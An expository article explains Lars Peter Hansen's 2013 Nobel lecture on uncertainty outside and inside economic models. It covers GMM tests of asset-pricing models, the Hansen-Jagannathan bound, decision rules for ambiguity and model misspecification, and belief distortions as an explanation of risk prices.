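# Lars Peter Hansen's Nobel lecture "Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models"

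## The lecture and the two places where uncertainty enters a model

Lars Peter Hansen, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the lecture *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (2013) in Stockholm on 8 December 2013 as a winner of that year's Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. He shared the prize with Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller for the empirical study of asset prices. Some observers found the combination puzzling because, as Campbell explains in *Empirical Asset Pricing* (2014), Fama thinks that models with rational investors can account for movements in asset prices, and Shiller does not. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated a working-paper version of the lecture, Hansen (2014), in August 2014. The *Journal of Political Economy* published it the same year, and it also appears in the annual volume *The Nobel Prizes*.

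Hansen's subject is a problem for anyone who puts chance into a model of the economy: uncertainty turns up in two places. Outside uncertainty is what the economist who estimates and tests the model does not know about its parameters or its correctness. Inside uncertainty is what the investors, firms or policymakers described by the model do not know when they decide. Take a model in which consumption grows at some average rate, with random ups and downs. The economist has a few decades of data and can only estimate the average. The investor in the model has to buy or sell shares without knowing next year's growth. Whether the investor is also unsure about the average is up to whoever writes the model, and most of the lecture concerns that choice. Hansen's central claim is that the doubts economists have about their models may trouble investors too, and that such doubts could help to explain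 asset prices. (He divides uncertainty into risk, ambiguity about which model is right, and possible misspecification of all of them.)

### Rational expectations

Early econometrics dealt only with uncertainty outside the model. But investment depends on what people expect, so a model of investment must include investors' forecasts. Some economists assumed that people expect no change, some assumed that people revise old forecasts gradually, and others used data on beliefs. None of these approaches established how forecasts would respond if the government changed its policy.

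John Muth in 1961 and Robert Lucas in 1972 introduced a different answer, rational expectations, in which people inside the model hold the probabilities that the model implies. If recessions follow one in three oil shocks in the model, its investors put the chance of a recession after an oil shock at one in three. The justification comes from the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages over many observations settle near their true values. A long history of data will reveal any parameter that stays fixed, so an economist can assume that people with that history have learned it. The argument is much weaker for a parameter that drifts or an event that happens twice in a century.

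Hansen thinks the assumption of rational expectations matters most for policy analysis. For example, a central bank might be able to raise output only by creating more inflation than people expect. If people revise their forecasts slowly, the bank can keep doing this for as long as it is willing to let inflation climb. If they know the rule the bank follows, the inflation doesn't surprise them and output doesn't rise. Rational expectations thus let an economist compare policies without counting on "systematically fooling people". The method compares settled regimes, though, and Hansen notes that it does not describe the transition between them.

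The assumption also links a model's equations. A good year for profits is a reason to invest if profits are persistent, and a much weaker one if they are not, so the parameter for the persistence of profits must also appear in the investment equation. Data can contradict that link, which makes the model easier to test. But the economist has to specify correctly what investors know. Hansen concedes that it is often unclear what information to attribute to them, how they should use it, and how confident they are in that use.

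### From a pricing equation to a test

His own way round this difficulty starts from one equation:

E[(S_{t+l}/S_t) Y_{t+l} | F_t] = Q_t

Q_t is the price of an asset today, at date t, and Y_{t+l} is what the asset will pay l periods later. F_t is everything the investor knows today, and E[ · | F_t] is the average over possible outcomes given that knowledge. The ratio S_{t+l}/S_t is a random variable called the stochastic discount factor. Multiplying the payoff by this factor and then averaging gives the asset's price. Unlike an ordinary discount factor, which is the same for every outcome, it is higher in bad times, when an extra dollar is worth more to the investor.

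Suppose that a boom and a slump are equally likely, and that the factor is 0.90 in the boom and 1.04 in the slump. A bond that pays 100 either way costs 97. A share that pays 120 in the boom and 80 in the slump also pays 100 on average, but it costs only 95.6 because it pays more in the boom, when investors value money less. The share's expected return is 4.6 per cent, against 3.1 per cent on the bond. This gap is a risk premium. It depends on the asset's exposure to the economic shock and on the risk price, the extra expected return that investors require per unit of exposure.

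Nobody outside the model can observe F_t, so the equation is not yet testable. Hansen places his 1982 generalized method of moments (GMM) in a tradition of "doing something without having to do everything." It lets economists estimate and test some of a model's equations without specifying the rest.

The method works with the pricing error, the discounted payoff minus the price. If that error averages zero given everything the investor knows, then it also averages zero given any smaller set of facts. The economist can therefore replace F_t with a few variables from public data, such as last month's return. Call any such variable an instrument, Z_t. Multiplying the error by the instrument and averaging over all dates gives

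E[((S_{t+l}/S_t) Y_{t+l} − Q_t) Z_t] = 0

An instrument amounts to a trading rule, such as buying more shares after a good month, and a correct discount factor must price that rule as well as the shares.

Economic theory must then supply a formula for S with a few unknown parameters, b. For each trial value of b, the economist computes the pricing errors, averages them over the T periods in the sample, and stacks the averages, one for each pairing of asset and instrument, in a vector g_T(b). By the law of large numbers, these averages are close to zero at the true b in a long sample. GMM picks the b that minimises g_T(b)′ W g_T(b), where W is a matrix of weights. In a second round, which Campbell sets out in full, the economist chooses W so that imprecisely measured averages get less weight. When there are more averages than parameters, usually no b makes them all zero, and the economist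 can use the remainder to test the model. If the model is right, T times the minimised value follows, in large samples, a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of averages minus the number of parameters. An improbably large value under that distribution is evidence against the model.

The economist does not have to describe how firms produce, which shocks hit the economy or what else investors know. But the economist must still make one strong assumption, rational expectations, because the method uses averages over historical data in place of averages over investors' probabilities, which is valid only if the two agree.

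### What the tests found

The standard formula for S describes a single representative consumer with what economists call power utility:

S_{t+1}/S_t = exp(−δ) (C_{t+1}/C_t)^{−ρ}

Here C is consumption and δ measures impatience. The parameter ρ measures both how much the consumer dislikes risk and how unwilling the consumer is to shift consumption from one period to another. When consumption falls, S rises, and it rises more if ρ is large.

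Hansen and Singleton (1982), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables Estimation of Nonlinear Rational Expectations Models*, estimated this model from the conditions for an investor's best choice, without solving for the whole equilibrium. They issued a correction in January 1984. In the handbook chapter *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*, the finance economist John Cochrane reports that the corrected estimates look sensible for one asset at a time. Risk aversion is small, though the margins of error are wide. When a stock return and a bond return are used together, the tests decisively reject the model.

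The reason is easiest to see in *Stochastic Consumption, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Asset Returns* (Hansen and Singleton, 1983). This second paper restricts the joint distribution of consumption and returns, which loses some of GMM's generality but makes the model linear in logarithms. The results below use monthly postwar data on Treasury bills and the New York Stock Exchange as a whole.

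| Consumption measure | Lags of consumption growth and returns used as instruments | Estimate of ρ (standard error) | Chi-square, 24 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondurables | 0 | 30.58 (34.06) | no test possible |
| Nondurables | 4 | 0.205 | 170.25 |
| Nondurables and services | 0 | 58.25 (66.57) | no test possible |
| Nondurables and services | 4 | 0.209 | 366.22 |

A chi-square variable with 24 degrees of freedom averages 24, so values of 170 and 366 reject the model by a wide margin. As Cochrane explains, two features of the data point to different values of ρ. Stocks returned far more than bills on average, yet consumption growth barely moves with stock returns, so only a very large ρ can account for the gap. But predictable changes in consumption growth are related to predictable changes in returns in a way that fits a small ρ. These predictable changes are better measured,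 so the estimate is near 0.2 when the instruments are included, which leaves the gap between stocks and bills unexplained. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott named that gap the equity premium puzzle in 1985.

A rejection of this kind gives little guidance about what to try next. Hansen and Jagannathan (1991), in *Implications of Security Market Data for Models of Dynamic Economies*, therefore set the utility function aside and worked out what any discount factor must look like if it is to price the assets correctly. Shiller had computed a first version of their bound in 1982, and Hansen had sharpened it in a published comment. The simplest case takes a few lines. Write S for the one-period factor and R for the return on stocks minus the return on bills. Borrowing at the bill rate to buy stocks costs nothing today, so E[S R] = 0. It follows that E[S] E[R] equals minus the covariance of S and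 R, which is minus their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. A correlation cannot fall below −1, and therefore

σ(S)/E[S] ≥ E[R]/σ(R)

The right-hand side is the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return per unit of volatility. Campbell takes a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the stock market and a riskless return of 3 per cent. The mean of S is then 1/1.03, or about 0.97, and its standard deviation must be at least 0.97 × 0.4, or 0.39. Under power utility the standard deviation of S is roughly ρ times that of consumption growth, which is about 0.01, so ρ has to be near 40. A consumer with ρ = 40 who faced an even chance of gaining or losing a tenth of all consumption would give up more than 8 per cent of it to avoid the gamble, compared with 1 per cent if ρ were 2.

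The figure of 40 depends on the sample. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Hansen-Jagannathan Bound* rebuilds the 1991 calculations with annual American data for 1891 to 1985, when consumption growth varied by about 3.3 per cent a year. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, the same shortcut gives a ρ of about 11. This value is still high, but it is not enough, because S must also have the right mean to match the return on safe assets. Of the nine values of ρ between 0 and 30 in QuantEcon's table, only 25 meets both conditions.

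The conflict over the mean is sharper in postwar data. Cochrane and Hansen (1992), in *Asset Pricing Explorations for Macroeconomics*, used quarterly data from 1947 to 1990 and again needed a ρ of at least 40 to make S volatile enough. At that value the model implies a riskless interest rate above 17 per cent a quarter. Even allowing for sampling error, their volatility test on stock and bill returns together rejects the model at the 5 per cent level for every ρ they tried from 5 to 50. The same test on the excess return alone is much less conclusive, with a probability value of 0.11 at ρ = 10. Average stock returns are hard to measure, and the case against power utility is strongest when the model must also explain the safe rate.

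Cochrane and Hansen also asked where the volatility of S comes from. Its expected value could move from quarter to quarter, or its outcomes could be widely spread around that expected value. The expected value determines the safe interest rate, which moves little, so most of the volatility has to come from the spread of outcomes. This means investors require a lot of compensation for the shocks that the next quarter may bring.

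Hansen also concludes that this compensation changes over time in important ways. A large average spread does not prove this by itself, but other evidence supports it. Campbell recounts how Fama and others found predictable changes in the excess returns on currencies and bonds, contrary to models with constant risk premia. A premium can change because the exposure to risk changes or because the price of risk does, and the discount factor isolates the price.

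Risk prices seem to rise in bad times. In Campbell and Cochrane's 1999 model, consumers get used to a standard of living and become far more averse to risk when their consumption falls towards it. Hansen calls the model influential but points out that it avoids extreme risk aversion only in good times. He writes that, as a statistician, he is intrigued by the possibility that apparent bouts of extreme risk aversion reflect investors' doubts about whether their models are correct, rather than risk aversion itself.

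### The asymmetry

Rational expectations rule out any difference between investors' probabilities and the true ones. If the two do differ, S will vary with the difference as well as with consumption, and an economist who assumes they agree will attribute all of the variation to attitudes to risk. The assumption also gives investors knowledge that the economist lacks. From average returns alone, Hansen and Singleton could not tell whether ρ was 1 or 60, and their tests cast doubt on the power-utility formula itself. Yet the consumer in their model knows the exact probability of every path that consumption and returns might take.

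## Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

To give the consumer in the model some of this doubt, an economist first has to decide what kind of doubt it is. Hansen describes the possibilities as a two-stage lottery, which first draws a model and then draws an outcome from that model's probabilities. He counts every setting of the parameters as a separate model, so a model with average growth of 1 per cent is different from one with 2 per cent.

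Risk is uncertainty about outcomes in the second stage, where the decision-maker takes one model and its probabilities as given. Ambiguity is uncertainty in the first stage about which model in a family is right, or how to weight the models. Misspecification is the possibility that a model, or every model in the family, is wrong in a way that matters. Every model is wrong somewhere because it simplifies on purpose, but for Hansen the serious criticism is that a model has missed something essential to the question.

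Hansen's slides for *The Economic Analysis of Uncertainty & Uncertainty in Economic Analysis* (2017) illustrate the idea with urns. A draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls is pure risk. If nobody knows how many balls are red, each possible mix is a model, and the urn is ambiguous. In another talk, written up by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Hansen described Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, in which people choose between two such urns. Many prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than blue there should prefer that urn when betting on blue. The 2017 slides add an urn whose contents change over time, so past draws may be little help in predicting the next.

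None of these urns quite captures misspecification. An urn of 100 balls in two colours can hold 101 different mixes, and one of them must be the right one. Ellsberg's experiment therefore leaves misspecification out, as Aydogan, Berger and colleagues point out in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023). A list of models of the economy, by contrast, may not include the right one. The lottery can draw only models on the list, and their weights already add up to one, which leaves no weight for a model that nobody has written down.

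In his formal treatment, Hansen brings misspecification back into the lottery by having the decision-maker consider a family of departures from a benchmark model, each assigning different probabilities to the same events. Doubt about the benchmark then becomes ambiguity about which member of the family is right. He adds that the family must be limited. If it contained every possible assignment of probabilities, the worst case for any choice would be its worst outcome.

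In *Distributionally Robust Portfolio Maximisation and Marginal Utility Pricing*, Obłój and Wiesel (2021) concede that the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification "may appear artificial", since a large enough class of models turns misspecification into ambiguity. They keep it as a guide, speaking of ambiguity when the class is a specific family, often with a few parameters, and of misspecification when the departures from the benchmark have no such form. The difference matters in practice even if it is one of degree. An investor can form an opinion about the relative merits of two growth models, but hardly about an infinite collection of distributions with no economic rationale.

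### Four ways to value a bet

Suppose someone can choose between a sure 45 and a bet that pays 100 or nothing. The chance of winning the bet is 0.7 under model A and 0.3 under model B. The chooser is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff, which for the bet is 70 under A and 30 under B.

Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage recommended assigning subjective probabilities to the models and averaging across them. With equal weights, the two stages reduce to a single lottery with an even chance of winning. The bet is then worth 50, and the chooser takes it. The chooser updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so a single win in a trial run would raise the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.7.

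Hansen calls this approach elegant but notes that both men were cautious about applying it. Savage wrote that one can usually determine personal probabilities "only very crudely". De Finetti, in correspondence with the statistician Arthur Dempster, called any opinion, especially the initial one, "only vaguely acceptable". He wanted to know how the answer would change under nearby initial opinions. For this bet, the sure 45 becomes the better choice when the weight on A drops below 0.375.

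Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more drastic change in 1989. In their max-min utility, the chooser considers a set of weights and ranks each choice by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set includes every possible weight, the bet is worth 30 and the chooser takes the 45. With only weights on A between 0.4 and 0.6, the bet is worth 46, so the chooser takes the bet instead.

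The max-min chooser values the bet at 30, as would someone certain of B, the worst-case model for this bet. But the chooser does not believe in B. The same person would also value the opposite bet, which pays 100 whenever the original one loses, at 30, because A is the worst case for that bet, even though the two bets together pay 100 for sure.

A third rule, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini set out in 2006 under the name of variational preferences, replaces the hard edge of the set with a penalty. The chooser considers all weights but adds a charge for moving away from the benchmark weights. A common charge is relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, equal to the expected log-likelihood ratio. If w is the weight on A and the benchmark is 0.5, the value of the bet is

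min over w of { 70w + 30(1 − w) + θ [w ln(w/0.5) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/0.5)] }

Each model's minimising weight is its benchmark weight multiplied by exp(−x/θ) and then rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Here x is the bet's average payoff under that model and θ is the penalty parameter. This shifts weight towards models under which the bet pays less on average. With θ at 20, the weight on A falls to 0.12 and the bet is worth 41.3, so the chooser prefers the sure 45. With θ at 100, the penalty for changing the weights is larger, so the weight on A falls only to 0.40. The bet is then worth 48.0, and the chooser takes it.

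Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. Their chooser keeps one set of weights, as in Savage's theory, but applies a concave function φ to each model's expected utility before averaging. This penalises a spread across models just as ordinary risk aversion penalises a spread across outcomes. If φ is the logarithm, the bet is worth the square root of 70 × 30, or 45.8, which is just enough for the chooser to accept it. If φ(x) is −exp(−x/θ), the values exactly match those under the entropy penalty. Hansen points out this equivalence, which means that an observer of such choices cannot tell whether the chooser doubts the weights or accepts them and dislikes the spread.

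All four rules rely on the list of models. If the true chance of winning is 0.2, neither A nor B is right, and the bet is worth 20 on average, so the max-min value of 30 is no longer a lower bound. The mistake is harmless when the alternative is a sure 45, because the max-min chooser declines the bet anyway. But if the alternative is a sure 25, even this very cautious chooser takes the bet and gets 5 less on average than the sure payment.

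### When no model on the list is right

Later theorists have tried to treat misspecification separately from ambiguity. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, takes the definitions from a 2016 paper by Hansen and Marinacci. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker assumes that the truth is somewhere in the family of models, and misspecification is the possibility that it lies outside. Formenti explains that someone who faces only ambiguity expects to learn from enough evidence which model is true, while someone who fears misspecification does not count on that. Because the distinction then depends on what the decision-maker expects to learn, it has some content even when the class of models is very large.

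Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, turned the idea into a decision rule. They separate structured models, which have some scientific or economic motivation, from unstructured ones, which are all the other probability distributions. In the most tractable version of the rule, the value of a choice is

min over p of { E_p[u] + λ min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

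Here Q is the set of structured models, p can be any distribution, E_p[u] is expected utility under p, and R is relative entropy. The second term is a penalty that is zero for structured models and grows with the distance from p to the nearest one. The other, unstructured models serve as a "protective belt" around the theories that the decision-maker takes seriously, and have no merit as theories themselves.

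In the example, Q contains A and B. The earlier penalty applied to changes in the weights on A and B, so the value could never fall below 30. This one applies to changes in the chance of winning itself. With λ at 100, the worst case is a 0.14 chance of winning, and the bet is worth 21. The chooser now takes a sure 25 instead, which is better if the true chance is 0.2. With λ at 500, the bet is worth 28, and the chooser takes it, the same mistake as before. The protection depends on λ, which the chooser has to supply. Even if the true model is not in Q, the true average payoff can fall short of the computed value by at most λ times the distance from the truth to the nearest structured model. If the true chance is 0.2 and λ is 100, the shortfall is at most 2.6.

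As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes max-min over the structured models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues conclude that someone who follows this max-min rule is neutral towards misspecification, even though the rule looks like extreme caution.

They derive the rule from axioms on two rankings. The first is incomplete. It places one choice above another only if that choice does better from the standpoint of every structured model, after allowing for departures from that model. The second is complete and cautious. Under it, the decision-maker takes a sure choice over an uncertain one unless the first ranking supports the uncertain one. In the 2026 version of the theory, which Formenti describes, the caution axiom is optional, so a decision-maker can fear misspecification without being pessimistic about which structured model is closest to the truth. With λ at 100, the bet is worth 58 from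 the standpoint of A and 21 from that of B, and someone who weights the two equally values it at about 40.

Formenti extends the theory to games in which players see only part of what their opponents do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to beliefs that the feedback cannot contradict. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming in the classical theory, but this no longer holds when players fear misspecification. Players who mix between actions in a Nash equilibrium do so because the actions have equal expected utility, and a player who doubts even a correct belief about the opponents may no longer find those actions equally good.

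### The Bayesian objection

These rules can lead to odd behaviour when information arrives between one decision and the next. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that this behaviour is odd enough to discredit the whole approach. Their draft of the previous year, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives the example of an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A max-min chooser holds a ticket that pays 10 if the ball is yellow, and can extend it to cover either black or red. Extending it to red makes it worth 6.67, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two in three. Extending it to black makes it worth only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls at all, so the chooser plans to pick red.

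Now someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The chooser updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black is now between one in three and one, and the chance of red is between zero and two in three. Black has the better worst case, so the chooser switches to black and ends up with the combination that was worth 3.33 at the start. A chooser who foresees the switch would pay up to 3.33 not to hear the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who prefers not to look at the data ought to be embarrassed. Someone with a single probability for each colour never has this problem, because Bayes' rule keeps the original plan optimal.

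The chooser could instead resolve to stick to the plan, but then choices depend on things that no longer matter. In a variant of the example, the chooser first decides whether to buy the prize on yellow. At a price of 3, the chooser buys it and picks red after hearing that the ball is not yellow. At any price above 3.33, the chooser declines and picks black after the same announcement. The remaining bet is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the chooser has paid for a prize that can no longer be won.

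Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009) that such results reflect an already well-known trade-off. A theorist may want to allow any attitude to ambiguity, to have people carry out their plans, and to have choices depend only on what can still happen. Ellsberg's choices violate the axiom that makes the last two compatible, so the theorist has to give up at least one of these aims. On his account, the chooser who avoids the announcement does value information, but not hearing it also commits them to their original plan, and in this case that commitment is worth more.

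Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They argue that commitment makes sense against an opponent or an addiction, but that people who dislike the consequences of how they handle uncertainty can handle it differently. Siniscalchi answers that a person may think the matter through and still hold the same preferences, and that a theorist who then calls those preferences irrational is only expressing a preference of his own. The two sides disagree about whether consistency over time is a requirement of reason or one desirable property among several, and worked examples cannot settle that.

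In work from 2003 that Hansen cites in the lecture, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider rule out the reversals by restricting the set of probabilities. If the chance of each possible announcement comes from any one member of the set, and the chances after the announcement come from any other, the combination must also belong to the set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the urn meets this condition if the announcement is about black but not if it is about yellow. In the second case, some combinations give black a chance of one in nine, although the chooser knows that a third of the balls are black.

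Adding the missing combinations would make the chooser consistent, but only by ignoring a known fact about the urn. The ticket on red and yellow would then have a worst-case value of zero, so the chooser would plan to pick black from the start. Epstein and Schneider's condition suits problems in which ambiguity concerns each period's news separately, such as next year's growth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not apply only to certain kinds of information.

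The objection matters less if ambiguity aversion only describes how investors behave, and Hansen uses it mainly to explain prices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake people make because they rightly distrust odds that someone else could rig, and carry the habit into experiments where nobody can. They add that economists who treat the choices as a bias still assume that the same people solve difficult saving and portfolio problems without error.

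### An experiment with three layers

Whether people in fact treat the three kinds of uncertainty differently is an empirical question. Aydogan and colleagues put it to 125 students at Bocconi University. Each student bet on the colour of a card, chose the colour, and stood to win €20. The decks differed in what the students knew:

- Simple risk: half of the cards were black and half were red.
- Two-stage risk: the deck came from a pile in which half of the decks were 25 per cent black and half were 75 per cent black.
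- Ambiguity: the pile held the same two types of deck, in unknown proportions.
- Misspecification: at least half of the pile consisted of these two types, and the rest might have any other composition.

A parallel set of bets used decks that were entirely red or entirely black instead of the 25 and 75 per cent decks. For every bet, the students made twelve choices between the bet and a sure sum, and the point at which they switched showed how much they valued the bet. The students valued the bets differently, although someone who follows Savage and has no reason to favour either colour would value them all equally. The table gives the average drop in value, in euros, as each layer is added to a bet with an expected payoff of €10.

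| Layer added | Decks of one colour | Decks 25% or 75% black | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage of risk | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Ambiguity | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Misspecification | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

On average, the students would give up 8.4 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid misspecification. The evidence for the second figure is weaker because the estimate of 0.37 is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the overall average is higher than the result for either type of deck, presumably because students with one missing answer still count in full. The students also knew that any unfamiliar deck would contain some percentage of black cards, so a long enough list of models would have covered every case. The experiment therefore measures a milder form of misspecification than an economic forecaster faces.

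Another doubt is that some students may simply have disliked complicated bets, since adding a second stage of risk had a large effect. Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 actuaries, one in ten of whom could actually receive a prize of €200. On average, the actuaries showed no significant dislike of two-stage risk, but they would still give up 13.1 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together, compared with 10.5 per cent for the students. In an online version, in which 740 people each saw only one of the three two-stage conditions, the figure was 11.2 per cent. Individuals varied a great deal. About a fifth of the students' choices fitted expected utility, and 72 per cent fitted theories that distinguish between the layers.

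## Investors who doubt their model: the argument from asset prices

The students and actuaries in the experiment gave up money to avoid odds they could not trust. Investors who do the same will pay less for risky assets, and Hansen builds the later part of the lecture on this possibility. His argument has four premises:

1. Asset prices require a discount factor S that varies a great deal, more than consumption and moderate risk aversion can produce.
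2. S is the product of a belief distortion M and a preference term S̃, so distorted beliefs can look like extreme risk aversion.
3. Some distortions are so small that even a long record would not expose them.
4. Investors who dislike ambiguity or fear misspecification act as if they held such beliefs, because they choose as though a worst-case model were true.

Conclusion: doubt about models may explain some of what economists have put down to risk aversion.

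The volatility bound supports the first premise, since a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 required a ρ near 40. The other three need more work.

### Beliefs inside the discount factor

Suppose investors average with their own probabilities, written Ẽ, and that S̃ contains only their preferences, such as the power-utility formula. They then price assets so that

Ẽ[(S̃_{t+l}/S̃_t) Y_{t+l} | F_t] = Q_t

An economist works with the benchmark model's probabilities instead. The belief distortion M is the likelihood ratio that converts one set into the other. If investors give an event a chance of 0.6 and the benchmark gives it 0.5, M is 1.2 when that event happens. Averaging with the investors' probabilities is the same as multiplying by M and averaging with the benchmark's:

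E[(M_{t+l}/M_t) (S̃_{t+l}/S̃_t) Y_{t+l} | F_t] = Q_t

This is the original pricing equation with S = M S̃. Because probabilities add up to one, the ratio M_{t+l}/M_t always averages one under the benchmark. Rational expectations are the special case where M always equals 1.

In the earlier example of a boom and a slump, the bond cost 97 and the share 95.6. Investors who do not mind risk, and who discount payoffs by a factor of 0.97, would pay the same prices if they put the chance of a slump at 53.6 per cent instead of 50. M is then 1.072 in the slump and 0.928 in the boom.

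Other economists might call such an M pessimism, overconfidence or "animal spirits". Hansen does not want to leave M unrestricted, because a separate story about beliefs for each puzzle does not produce a model that anyone can test or use for policy. He limits M according to how easily it could be detected in data.

### How long pessimism could go unnoticed

A statistician comparing the two models would also compute M_t, which is the likelihood of the data up to date t under the investors' model divided by their likelihood under the benchmark. If the benchmark is true, the statistician picks the wrong model when M_t is above 1. For any α between 0 and 1, the chance of this error is at most E[M_t^α]. That average typically shrinks at a steady rate as data accumulate, and the fastest rate that any α gives is a measure introduced by the statistician Herman Chernoff. The rate is the same if the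 models swap roles. When the rate is low, the statistician can't easily tell which model is right, even with a long history of data.

Suppose log consumption growth is normal with a standard deviation of 1 per cent a year, ρ is 5, and the standard deviation of S has to be 0.4 times its mean. Preferences alone give a ratio of only about 0.05. If investors act as if mean growth were h standard deviations lower, log S is normal with standard deviation s = h + 0.05. The ratio is then √(exp(s²) − 1), which equals 0.4 when s is 0.385. So h is 0.335, and investors must act as if mean growth were about 0.34 percentage points a year lower.

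Chernoff's rate in this example is h²/8, or 0.014 a year, so the bound on the error halves about every 49 years. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, the exact probability that a test between them picks the wrong one after T years is Φ(−h√T/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This probability is 12 per cent after 50 years and 5 per cent after 100. Monthly data would not help, because the precision of an average growth rate depends on how many years the record covers.

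The 12 per cent standard is fairly lenient, though. The average of 50 years of growth has a standard error of 0.14 points, so the pessimistic mean lies 2.4 standard errors below the benchmark mean. If the sample average equalled the benchmark mean, a conventional 5 per cent test would reject the pessimistic model. The third premise is plausible for investors with a few decades of relevant data but doubtful for those with a century.

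### From doubt to a worst-case model

Nothing so far explains why investors would lean towards low growth. The fourth premise supplies a reason. Take the penalised rule of the previous section, and let V be the value an investor places on everything that follows a given outcome. The worst case solves

min over M of { E[M V] + θ E[M log M] }, subject to E[M] = 1

The second term is θ times relative entropy. Setting the derivative to zero for each outcome makes V + θ log M the same everywhere, and therefore

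M = exp(−V/θ) / E[exp(−V/θ)]

Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, gives the same formula, which economists call exponential tilting, for an investor who makes a decision each period. If one outcome is worth θ less than another, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, or about 2.72, so a small θ means strong doubt.

With logarithmic utility and independent normal growth, V is linear in log consumption. Tilting a normal distribution in this way lowers its mean without changing its variance, which is the distortion in the growth example. Like the max-min chooser, the investor acts on the worst case without believing it is true.

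### Why the price of uncertainty moves

In this simple case the tilt is the same every year, so it cannot explain why risk prices rise in bad times. Many models produce this variation by assuming that volatility changes at random, which Hansen calls "a rather superficial success" because they don't explain why volatility changes. He prefers a mechanism from *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010).

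Hansen and Sargent's representative consumer considers two models of American consumption per head between 1948 and 2009. In one, 99 per cent of a change in expected growth survives into the next quarter, and in the other about half does. Hansen and Sargent chose the remaining parameters so that the models fit equally well. A Bayesian who gave the models equal weights at the start would return to equal weights at the end of the period.

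Yet the two models imply very different futures for the consumer. Suppose expected growth for the next quarter is 0.1 percentage points below average. The shortfalls eventually lower consumption by 10 per cent if growth is highly persistent, but by only 0.2 per cent if it is not. The gains differ just as much when expected growth is 0.1 points above average. The consumer therefore has reason to fear persistence when expected growth is low and to welcome it when expected growth is high.

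The consumer tilts the weights on the models using the same exponential formula. The persistent model is generally worse for the consumer because its shocks last. The part of the gap in value between the models that does not depend on recent growth would alone turn equal weights into about 99 to 1 in favor of the persistent model. The gap widens after weak growth and narrows after strong growth. The worst case shifts with it, and the extra return that investors require for uncertainty tends to rise in bad times.

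Good news about consumption can make the feared persistent model more probable, so the consumer is sometimes averse to it. Hansen and Sargent present their example as an illustration and fit it to consumption data, not to returns. The example shows that doubt can move risk prices in the right direction, but they don't test whether it moves them by the right amount.

Later versions depend less on this choice between two fixed models. In a 2019 paper by Hansen and Sargent, a representative investor doubts both the size and the persistence of growth, and especially fears that low growth will last and high growth will not. Christensen's benchmark combines several forecasting models, with weights that depend on the state of the economy. In the resulting worst case, the distribution of consumption growth has a much fatter left tail in bad states than in good ones.

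### Objections to the premises

**Prices alone cannot separate M from S̃.** In the growth example, all the combinations below give the same volatility ratio of 0.4.

| Risk aversion ρ | Reduction in mean growth (points a year) | Test error after 50 years | Test error after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 12% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.19 | 26% | 18% |
| 38.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

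Under power utility, the safe interest rate can help to tell the rows apart. If growth averages 2 per cent and consumers are not impatient, the continuously compounded safe rate is about 70 per cent a year in the last row, 8 per cent in the second and under 2 per cent in the first. But many economists now use recursive utility, which separates dislike of risk from unwillingness to shift consumption over time. An investor with such preferences can have a risk aversion of 38.5, no doubts, and the same safe rate and risk prices as the doubtful investor in the first row.

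Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014) show in *Misspecified Recovery* that any change in the assumed probabilities can be offset by a change in the discount factor, so an economist has to restrict one or the other. Stephen Ross proposed a restriction in 2015 under which prices reveal beliefs. It requires a price for every possible state of the economy and a discount factor with no permanent component, and many standard models violate the second condition.

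Hansen accepts the point, so he holds risk aversion at a moderate level and measures how large the distortion then has to be. He adds that axioms can distinguish ambiguity aversion from risk aversion in principle, but that the distinction may not appear in data.

**The penalty θ is a free parameter.** An economist can match almost any risk price by making θ small enough. Hansen would choose θ by how hard it is to tell the worst-case model from the benchmark model. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) did this for a well-known model with high risk aversion. They reinterpreted the risk-aversion parameter as a measure of doubt and calibrated it by model detection instead of by people's attitudes to gambles. Under this interpretation, high risk prices are evidence about the benefit of removing doubt about the model rather than the benefit of smoothing out booms and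 recessions.

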